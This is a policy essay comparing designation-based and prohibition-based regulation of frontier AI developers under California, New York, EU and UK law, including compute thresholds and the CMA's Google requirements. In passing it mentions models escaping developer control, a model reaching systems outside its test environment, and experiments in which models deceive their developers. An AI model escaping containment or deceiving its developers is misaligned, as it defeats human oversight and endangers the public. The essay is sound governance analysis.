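# Regulating the safety conduct of frontier AI developers in advance: designated firms with adjustable requirements, or fixed lists of prohibited practices

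## What is being regulated, and the two approaches

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Few companies qualify. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts five to ten in the United States and puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have begun to regulate the safety conduct of these companies, meaning what they do about severe risk in training, testing, containment, security, internal use, release and incident reporting. Binding duties that apply before anyone has shown harm are called ex ante conduct regulation. Lawmakers drafting such duties must decide how much to settle in the statute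 and how much to leave to an authority that can change its requirements later.

### From training to release

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until it predicts that data well. Further training rewards useful behaviour. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, so the developer has to test for them afterwards. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the tests can miss them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for government intervention, starts from this problem.

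A model can cause severe harm before it is released. A capable model may reach systems outside its test environment, as happened in July 2026. Developers also use new models in their own software work and research before releasing them, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Releasing a model creates further risks. A developer that offers the model through an app or a programming interface keeps the weights and can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the service, but users still find ways past the safeguards. Users also connect models to other software (scaffolding), which, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, can give the system abilities that the model alone lacked. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its control, because copies spread and nobody can recall them.

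California's SB 53 is the first American statute on frontier AI safety. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. EU law covers a wider range of risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, includes discrimination and disinformation at scale alongside weapons and loss of control.

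### Why lawmakers act before harm

The law ordinarily deals with dangerous conduct through liability. Injured people sue, and the prospect of paying damages makes the firm careful. One advantage is that the developer, which knows its own systems better than any official does, can choose the cheapest precaution. Another is that no authority has to guess in advance which risks will prove real.

Liability works less well at the scale of harm that worries lawmakers here, because money is a poor remedy for mass death and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Under SB 53, the heaviest duties begin at annual revenue of $500 million, and property damage counts as catastrophic from $1 billion. A developer at the bottom of that revenue range could therefore cause damage worth two years of its revenue and still be near the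 threshold for a catastrophe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, for now, the main task of frontier regulation is to let the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are while dangerous properties are still emerging. Lawsuits come too late to provide this information. They concede that the evidence is unsettled. For example, researchers dispute whether experiments in which models deceive their developers predict how models will behave outside the laboratory. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to require testing and reporting than to require developers to halt work.

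A legislature can also use both instruments at once. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans and let the state's attorney general seek damages when a failure to take reasonable care led to critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed SB 53 a year later. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 relies mainly on publication, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

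### The two approaches

One approach is for an authority to designate a firm, formally deciding that the regime applies to it, and then set adjustable requirements that the authority can later vary or revoke. The clearest working example is in British competition law, under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has nine months to investigate whether a firm has "strategic market status" in a digital activity. If it decides that the firm does, the designation lasts five years. The CMA may then publish a proposed conduct requirement, consult the public and impose the requirement by a notice that includes its reasons. It must consult again before changing or withdrawing a requirement, and must keep reviewing whether each one works.

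Every requirement the CMA imposes must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also be of a type that Parliament has permitted, such as one that stops a firm from favouring its own products. Ministers can change the permitted types only by regulations that Parliament approves.

The other approach starts from the conduct. The legislature writes fixed prohibitions into the statute, worded the same for everyone they cover, and an authority enforces them. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, bans a list of AI practices that the legislature considers incompatible with the Union's values, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Adding to the list requires new legislation. The latest is the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, EUR-Lex edition), which adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without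 their consent.

A fixed prohibition can still be imprecise. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which settles what is allowed before anyone acts, from a standard, which leaves the matter to be judged case by case. Either can appear in a statute or in a regulator's notice, and the new EU bans contain both. A provider may not market a system intended to produce the forbidden material, which is close to a rule. A provider whose system has some other purpose breaks the law if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures against it. What counts as adequate depends on the state of the art, so the required safeguards can become stricter as engineering improves, without any change to the wording of the law.

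### Two choices inside the contrast

The contrast between designated firms with adjustable requirements and a fixed list of prohibited practices combines two decisions that a legislature can make separately. It must decide whether firms come into scope by designation or automatically, usually by crossing a threshold such as training compute or revenue. It must also decide who writes the duties.

Five laws show the possible combinations.

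- Under the UK digital markets regime, the CMA designates a firm and then writes requirements for that firm alone.
- Under the EU Digital Markets Act, in EUR-Lex's consolidated text of the *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the European Commission designates a firm as a "gatekeeper", which then has six months to comply with obligations that the legislature has already written.
- Article 5 of the AI Act applies to anyone who markets or uses an AI system in a listed way, without designation and whatever the firm's size.
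- The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply to models with high-impact capabilities, or to models that the Commission decides are equivalent, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51* provides, and the legislature has written them broadly enough to leave much of the detail to a code of practice, to technical standards or to the Commission's assessment.
- California's SB 53 takes in a developer automatically, by training compute and, for the heavier duties, revenue, and obliges a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework whose thresholds and safeguards it chooses itself.

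| | Legislature writes the duties | Regulator writes the duties, or much of their detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic scope** | AI Act, Article 5; SB 53 (the developer supplies the content) | AI Act, systemic-risk duties (with designation as a second route) |
| **Scope by designation** | EU Digital Markets Act | UK digital markets regime |

Two of the placements are rough. The systemic-risk duties straddle both lines of the grid. The statute sets their headings, which are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risk, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. But *Article 55, EU AI Act* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, which gives the Commission a large say in what the headings mean. SB 53 also fits the grid badly, because the regulated company supplies most of the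 substance.

The UK regime and Article 5 differ both in how firms come into scope and in who writes the duties, so if one worked better than the other, nobody could tell which difference was the cause. The Digital Markets Act shares designation with the UK regime and legislative drafting with Article 5, so comparing it with the UK regime comes closest to isolating the effect of who writes the duties. A legislature could copy the Act's approach for AI, with designated developers and a fixed list of things they may not do.

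### What carries over from competition law

None of the three AI laws on the grid gives a regulator full power to designate a developer and write its duties. The laws are also new. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the EU's systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers began to apply only a year later.

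Competition law has a longer record and has tried both approaches on large technology firms. Traditionally, competition authorities had to prove an infringement before they could intervene. Andriychuk (2023), in *EU Digital Competition Law*, reports reformers' complaint that in digital markets this produced scattered remedies, which often arrived after potential competitors had gone. The EU legislated in 2022 and the UK in 2024. Both chose to designate firms and impose duties in advance, but they differ in how far they tailor those duties to each firm, so most of the usable evidence comes from these two regimes. That evidence should be used with care for three reasons.

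Harm from a safety failure may be irreversible. When the CMA finds a breach of its competition requirements, it can order the firm to stop, to prevent a repetition and to address the damage. A rival that has lost customers can sometimes win them back (though not always, as the reformers' own complaint implies), but no order can undo deaths or retrieve copied model weights. The CMA has six months to finish a conduct investigation, which is tolerable for competition cases but looks slow for safety. It can make an interim order sooner to prevent significant damage, but only over a suspected breach of an existing requirement, which is little help against a danger that nobody had foreseen.

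The regulator may also know far less than the firm. Competition authorities face secretive companies too, but they can look up turnover, count users and read contract terms, and the businesses that are harmed have good reason to complain. No outside business can see a dangerous capability in an unreleased model and report it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this area, and even the developer may not know what its model can do. This weakens the case for letting a regulator write detailed requirements, but it hardly strengthens the case for a fixed list, since legislators know even less and take longer to correct a mistake.

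The competition regimes assume that market power lasts, whereas AI capabilities can change greatly within a few years. The CMA must look at least five years ahead before it designates a firm, and the Digital Markets Act presumes an entrenched position from three years of user numbers. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill's compute threshold would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes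 how an administration committed to deregulation then briefly explored government review of models before release. By June the administration had settled on a voluntary scheme.

The speed of AI development seems to make the competition model's long-lived duties harder to borrow than its designation of firms. A list of leading developers may stay accurate for some years, as a list of dominant platforms does, even while the risks from their models change within months.

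### Flexibility, predictability and enforceability

Arguments over the two approaches often depend on what these three words mean, and each word is very vague until someone specifies how to check whether it applies.

Flexibility here means how quickly a newly discovered risk can lead to a binding change in what a firm must do, and how many separate decisions that takes. Both can be measured from dates and procedures. Under the UK regime, the CMA can itself change the requirements for a single firm after a public consultation, whereas a new ban in Article 5 needs the agreement of the EU's legislature and binds everyone. Flexibility also includes the ability to relax a duty, so a regime that can only add requirements is not very flexible.

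Predictability is the extent to which a firm can work out, before it acts, whether the law covers it, what the law requires and how long the requirement will last. SB 53 addresses the first question by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it recommends each year whether to update the statute's definitions, to consider whether a developer could tell that it was covered before it began to train or deploy a model. A law can be clear on one of these questions and unclear on another. Under the new Article 5 bans, for example, a provider can be confident that it is covered but much less sure which safeguards are adequate.

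Enforceability is the ability of someone outside the firm to detect a breach, prove it and act in time to prevent or limit the harm. The same passage of SB 53 favours definitions that parties other than the developer can verify, and this idea can be extended from coverage to duties. An outsider can see whether a company has published a document, but it is much harder to see whether its staff tested a model properly before using it internally. A duty can also score highly on enforceability and still achieve little. Andriychuk notes that experience with earlier digital rules suggests the biggest firms find it easy to comply with the letter of clear and detailed rules, most of which did little to change the markets they were meant to open.

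## Deciding which developers are covered

Statutes covering frontier developers draw on two competing ideas of what makes a model "frontier". Toner and Fist, drawing on expert workshops that two Washington research groups held in 2023, distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above some fixed level of risk. A model leaves the first group when better ones arrive, but the second group only grows, because a model that could help build a weapon last year can still do so after it has become ordinary. Toner and Fist preferred to target the cutting edge, where governments know least and most need to see what is happening. A law that does this will eventually stop covering models whose capabilities are still dangerous.

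### Automatic thresholds in three American states

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for computing power and revenue. In AGORA's copy, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Developers, rather than officials, determine whether they meet these thresholds. Because the definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use", coverage starts when the training run does. A developer that believes the law doesn't cover it can act on that belief, and a court would decide the question only if the state's attorney general brought a case.

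A large developer leaves the heavier duties behind just as informally, in the year after its revenue falls to $500 million or below. The compute test has no equivalent provision, because it covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. On that wording, a company that crossed the compute threshold once remains a frontier developer permanently, although it would have few duties if it released nothing new.

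New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The original version also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and adopted California's definitions in nearly the same words, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. New York's law still differs from California's in that it exempts universities engaged in academic research and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act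 to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois has followed with a statute that matches California's test, Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also shares California's definitions of an affiliate and a catastrophic risk. Because the three states use the same test, a developer will not be covered in one and not in another, but any mistake in California's test now applies in all three.

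Correcting such a mistake takes a new statute. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors removed this power and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. The law now provides only for yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. California deliberately gave up a flexible threshold for one that is more predictable for firms.

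### Presumption and designation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also starts with a number, but officials can depart from it in both directions. The Act brings a model into scope if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard changes as the field advances. Because this definition gives no number to calculate, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

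Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can learn this before training ends. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. Maldonado understands this as a chance to show that the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in scope.

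The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider. Some describe how the model was made, such as its number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, and the compute, cost or energy used in training. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The rest concern its market reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A very widely used model could therefore be covered even if its abilities are unremarkable.

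A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The threshold can change faster than California's. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

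The Digital Markets Act takes a similar approach to companies. Under Article 3, a gatekeeper is a company that has a significant impact on the internal market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and holds an entrenched position or can be expected to hold one soon. The Commission presumes that a company meets these criteria if it has had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the Union for three years, or has a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union. The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation, which it aims to finish within a year. It reviews every designation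 at least every three years.

Companies have used the rebuttal with some success. When the Commission announced its first gatekeepers in September 2023, it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPad operating system even though the system had missed the threshold for users. Officials decided most cases with little effort by applying the thresholds, and spent their time on the doubtful ones. A safety regulator short of technical staff would have good reason to do the same, but its doubtful cases would be harder, because a browser's users are much easier to count than the damage a model could do is to estimate.

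### Full investigation in the United Kingdom

The British regime can cover only firms with turnover of more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, and it does not presume that firms above this threshold are covered. The CMA must first investigate and find that a firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK. Strategic significance can rest on the firm's size, the number of other businesses that depend on the activity, the firm's ability to extend its power into other activities, or its influence over how others behave.

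The CMA publishes a proposed decision and hears the firm's objections before it decides. It can extend the nine-month limit by three months for special reasons. It opened its investigation into Google's search business in January 2025 and designated the company in October. A firm can appeal the decision to a specialist tribunal. The CMA can renew the five-year designation after a further investigation, or end it early if circumstances change.

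Under the British method, the authority has to justify every designation with evidence about the particular firm, which makes it difficult to burden the wrong company by accident. But this takes time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared, so an investigation of one model could easily last longer than that model stays at the frontier. The delay would matter less if the authority investigated the company, whose position is more stable. Borrowing the turnover floors would make less sense, since revenue measures commercial success and has no direct connection with danger.

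### A classified benchmark in the United States

The American federal government has tried to measure directly how dangerous models are. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

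Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or clearance, and it creates no right enforceable against the government. It also provides no way to contest a designation, though a developer that dislikes the result can presumably stop cooperating.

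Outsiders know very little about the test. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House declared the framework final on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not published the framework more than a month later. A developer cannot tell from public sources whether its next model will count, so the scheme does badly on predictability.

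The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, carry out the assessments while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take longer and cost more. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests a cheaper remedy from export control, where the government has long published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its assessment methods secret. With a public compute or capability threshold, a developer could know that a review is coming without learning what the reviewers look for.

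Secrecy does stop developers from training a model to score just below the threshold. The scheme is also limited because its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

### Why training compute is losing its grip

Except for the classified benchmark, every AI-specific test so far relies on training compute, which was chosen for good reasons. Toner and Fist explain that, for a given type of model, more training compute goes with more capability. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms without naming them, and a developer can estimate its compute in advance.

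A common way to estimate the number of operations needed to train a model is to multiply its parameters by the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just enough to meet California's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that threshold, and SB 1047's supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Maldonado traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued when no model had reached it.

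The approximation leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A reasoning model such as o1 does better on many tasks when it generates more reasoning tokens before answering. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on training compute misses the difference, even if the model can produce a working cyberattack only with the longer reasoning.

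Distillation also weakens the link between training computation and capability, because a small model trained on a larger one's output may inherit much of what the larger model could do. Suppose that a developer has the trillion-parameter model above generate ten trillion tokens of text and uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eightieth of California's threshold and an eighth of Europe's. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the small model exceeds the European threshold only if those count. The AI Act's recitals count computation used to generate synthetic data. California's definition lists the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

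It is also unclear which computation should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation in a failed run that has to restart should count twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Toner and Fist's description of compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify was fair in 2023, when nearly all the computation went into one initial run. But Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates from 2025 that later stages took 10 to 20 per cent, and that share is expected to grow. Developers could also exploit this uncertainty to avoid being covered. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

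The threshold also covers too many models if the aim is to watch the cutting edge. Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those would be behind the frontier by then, so the law would spread a small staff over many unremarkable models. Covering 200 models may be right if the aim is to regulate everything above a fixed level of danger, but that assumes compute indicates danger, and it is becoming a less reliable indicator.

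The number is still useful as a first filter that a developer can easily apply before it starts. The problem arises when nobody has the power to add a model that the filter missed, as in the three American states.

### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that whether a law covers a developer should depend on features of the company. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

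Proponents of regulating developers rather than individual models argue that some risks come from how a company operates, not from the properties of any model. A developer may guard a powerful training method badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Other risks come from combinations of models, for example when a company runs dozens of small models together as one system, or owns a highly autonomous model that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker one that does. Rules written for single models would miss all of these risks. Proponents compare drugs with banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law accordingly regulates drugs one by one and banks largely as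 institutions.

This premise is persuasive about what duties to impose, but it does not settle who should be covered. A law can select companies based on the models they develop and then regulate everything those companies do. SB 53 comes close to this. It starts with a compute test, but its duties extend to a large developer's internal governance and its own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step.

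Their case against making the hybrid permanent also depends on the premise that no feature of a model makes a good trigger. Compute is becoming a worse proxy, for the reasons above. The obvious alternative, a trigger based on the dangerous property itself, such as a tendency to deceive, would be hard to apply because researchers disagree about what to measure, and the property may emerge during training, when it is hardest to detect. It would also reward developers for not looking, since a developer that never looked for the property would never be covered. They think rules aimed at uses are no better, because a user cannot detect a flaw that training has built into a model, and broad rules on use burden many small businesses. They argue that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before posting a job advertisement on social media.

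The remaining premise is that companies change more slowly than models, and in ways legislators can follow. Lawmakers can understand a budget even if they don't know what reinforcement learning is. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups and lets officials concentrate their scarce expertise on a few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

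Covering the company rather than each model avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which is awkward when developers adjust their systems constantly. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability it has found in any system it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between.

The sample wording brings back some of the vagueness it was meant to avoid, because it counts only spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A large technology company would have to decide how much of its research budget fits this phrase, and its accountants could argue about the amount much as engineers argue about compute. A test based on total spending on computing, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as an option, would be easier to check.

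Companies might also split themselves up so that no part crosses the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in corporate, labour and banking law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. The state laws support their argument, since these laws count the combined revenue of all affiliates.

New entrants are harder to cover. Unlike a test based on last year's revenue, one that counts planned spending can cover a well-funded newcomer in its first year. Neither test covers a newcomer that reaches the frontier cheaply. The spending test therefore depends on the frontier staying expensive to reach, and better algorithms, which are already making the compute test less effective, could change that.

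The most serious objection concerns small firms behind the frontier. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, the largest spenders will be only part of the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They maintain that the leading companies would still need special oversight. That seems right, but it means their proposal covers only the cutting edge, and another law would have to cover developers behind it whose models reach a fixed level of risk. California's legislature took a similar position in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

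### Four invented developers

The differences between the tests show up most clearly on concrete cases. All the figures here are invented.

- The incumbent has $80 billion in revenue, £4 billion of it in the UK, and a search engine with 100 million monthly users in the EU. It spends $12 billion a year on AI research and trained its best model with 4 × 10^26 operations.
- The laboratory has $60 million in revenue and spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money. Its model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, is the best in the world at finding software flaws, and it sells access in America and Europe.
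- The overseas developer, based outside the United States and the EU, has $3 billion in revenue, very little of it British, and a research budget of $700 million. It trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations and published the weights for anyone to download.
- The fine-tuner is an American company with $900 million in revenue. It downloaded another firm's published model, which had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and used 10^23 more to specialise it in attacking computer networks.

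| Test | Incumbent | Laboratory | Overseas developer | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Covered in full | Covered, lighter duties only | Missed | Missed |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Covered, hard to enforce | Probably missed |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Covered for its search engine | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| UK digital markets regime | Possible after an investigation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
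| US executive order | If it takes part | If it takes part | Probably missed | Doubtful |
| $1 billion research spending | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |

The incumbent is the only developer that every test could cover, but both competition regimes would designate it for the wrong reason, its position in search. When the CMA designated Google, it included the AI-written summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being. A government that extended its list of dominant platforms to cover AI safety would regulate the incumbent's model only by coincidence and would have no power over the laboratory.

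The laboratory shows the weakness of revenue tests. It arguably has the most dangerous model of the four, but the American state laws would not require it to write a safety framework because it has few customers. They would still require it to publish a basic report about the model and to report serious incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test covers the laboratory fully, which is a strong argument for that test.

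The overseas developer is at six times the European threshold for presuming systemic risk, but only a little over half the American threshold, which is ten times higher. The AI Act exempts some open models from lighter duties, but not those with systemic risk. Enforcement against a company with no European offices would still be difficult, particularly once the weights had spread. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that vetting under the executive order would focus on top-tier products from American developers.

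Under California's wording, the fine-tuner's finished model probably is a frontier model, since the count includes the original training run. But the fine-tuner is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10^26 operations and the fine-tuner used a thousandth of that. New York's matching definition is usually read the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. In Europe, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Here that would be 4 × 10^25 operations, 400 times what the fine-tuner used.

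Lowering the thresholds would not solve this, because any threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuner would also cover many harmless companies that adapt models for customer service or translation. A capability test could identify the fine-tuner, but only after somebody had tested its model, and no agency could test every modified copy of every open model. The AI Act, which combines a low threshold with a power to designate by name, probably comes closest to covering the other three sensibly. For the fine-tuner, a prohibition that binds everyone, like those in Article 5, has a clear advantage because it needs no list of covered firms. A ban on marketing AI systems built to attack computer networks, for example, would apply to both the fine-tuner and the incumbent.

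## Writing adjustable requirements for a designated firm

After designating a firm under the UK regime, the CMA decides whether to write requirements for it. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* doesn't oblige the CMA to write any, and designation alone doesn't change what the firm has to do. Parliament did limit what the CMA can put in a requirement and how it can impose one.

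### What the CMA may require

The three objectives that a requirement can serve all concern the firm's users. Fair dealing means the firm treats users fairly and on reasonable terms. Open choices means users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other companies. Trust and transparency means users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it. The CMA also counts businesses as users, including those whose pages appear in Google's search results.

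Parliament has permitted thirteen types of requirement. Five oblige the firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints effectively, give clear information, explain important changes in good time, and present options and default settings so that users can decide in their own interests. The other eight let the CMA stop conduct such as discriminating between users, restricting interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together) or using data unfairly.

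The UK regime therefore includes a fixed list, but Parliament listed subjects and left the CMA to write the rules. "Using data unfairly" would be far too vague as a prohibition if a firm had to obey it directly. It works better as a limit on what the CMA may write rules about, because the firm only has to obey the detailed rules.

In *Google's general search services* (2026), which introduced its first consultation on requirements, the CMA explains how it gets to that text. It first identifies a specific aim, then looks for a requirement that would achieve it, and then asks whether the requirement is proportionate. A proportionate requirement meets four conditions:

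- It is effective in achieving its aim.
- It is no more onerous than it needs to be.
- It is the least onerous option, if the CMA has found several that would be equally effective.
- It does not produce disadvantages out of proportion to the aim.

The CMA must pay particular attention to the likely benefits for consumers. It weighs costs and benefits together, usually without trying to put exact figures on them.

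After the public consultation, the CMA issues a final notice, which must state the requirement's objective, permitted type, expected consumer benefits and start date. The notice is usually accompanied by interpretative notes, which explain how the CMA understands the wording, and a compliance reporting notice, which sets out what evidence the firm must send and how often. Only the requirement itself sets the conduct duty, so it matters a good deal to the firm whether an exception appears there or in the notes.

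The CMA can vary or revoke a requirement at any time, but the Act treats varying a requirement as imposing a new one, so the same proportionality test applies. A requirement lapses when the firm's designation ends, unless the CMA makes transitional arrangements or designates the firm again and carries the requirement over.

### Google search, from investigation to requirements

The CMA first used these powers on Google's search business. Its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, gives the early dates, and later notices give the rest.

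| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | The CMA opens its investigation |
| 24 June 2025 | It proposes to designate Google and publishes a "roadmap" of possible requirements |
| 10 October 2025 | It designates Google |
| 28 January 2026 | It proposes four requirements and consults until 25 February |
| 3 June 2026 | It imposes the publisher requirement |
| 17 June 2026 | It imposes the fair-ranking and data-portability requirements |
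| 23 September 2026 | It revises the user-choice proposal and consults again until 9 October |
| 26 October 2026 | It publishes the responses on user choice |

The CMA had found that Google handled over 90 per cent of UK queries on traditional search engines for at least 15 years, so website owners cannot realistically refuse to let it copy their pages for its search index. Google had begun to use the same pages to write AI answers, which sent fewer readers to the sites. Under the publisher requirement, summarised in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over that use and tell them how users engage with their content in AI features. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and publish explanations of how it uses and attributes the content.

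Data portability was much less contentious. Google already offered a tool that let people transfer their search data to other companies. The businesses that relied on it feared that Google might withdraw it, and the CMA thought this fear was holding back investment. The requirement turned a voluntary practice into a duty. A safety regulator could use adjustable requirements in the same way, to stop a developer from dropping a good practice it already follows.

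The user-choice proposal has taken the longest. In January the CMA proposed that Google show people a choice of search services on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, and make it easier to switch later. By September people were using AI assistants such as ChatGPT to search, and Google's existing choice screens left these out. The CMA (2026) therefore proposed to admit assistants that meet technical and security criteria, to admit only search providers that attribute publishers' content fairly, and to prompt users every year. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Chrome users on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices would be unable to skip the screen and would get a trial of at least a week.

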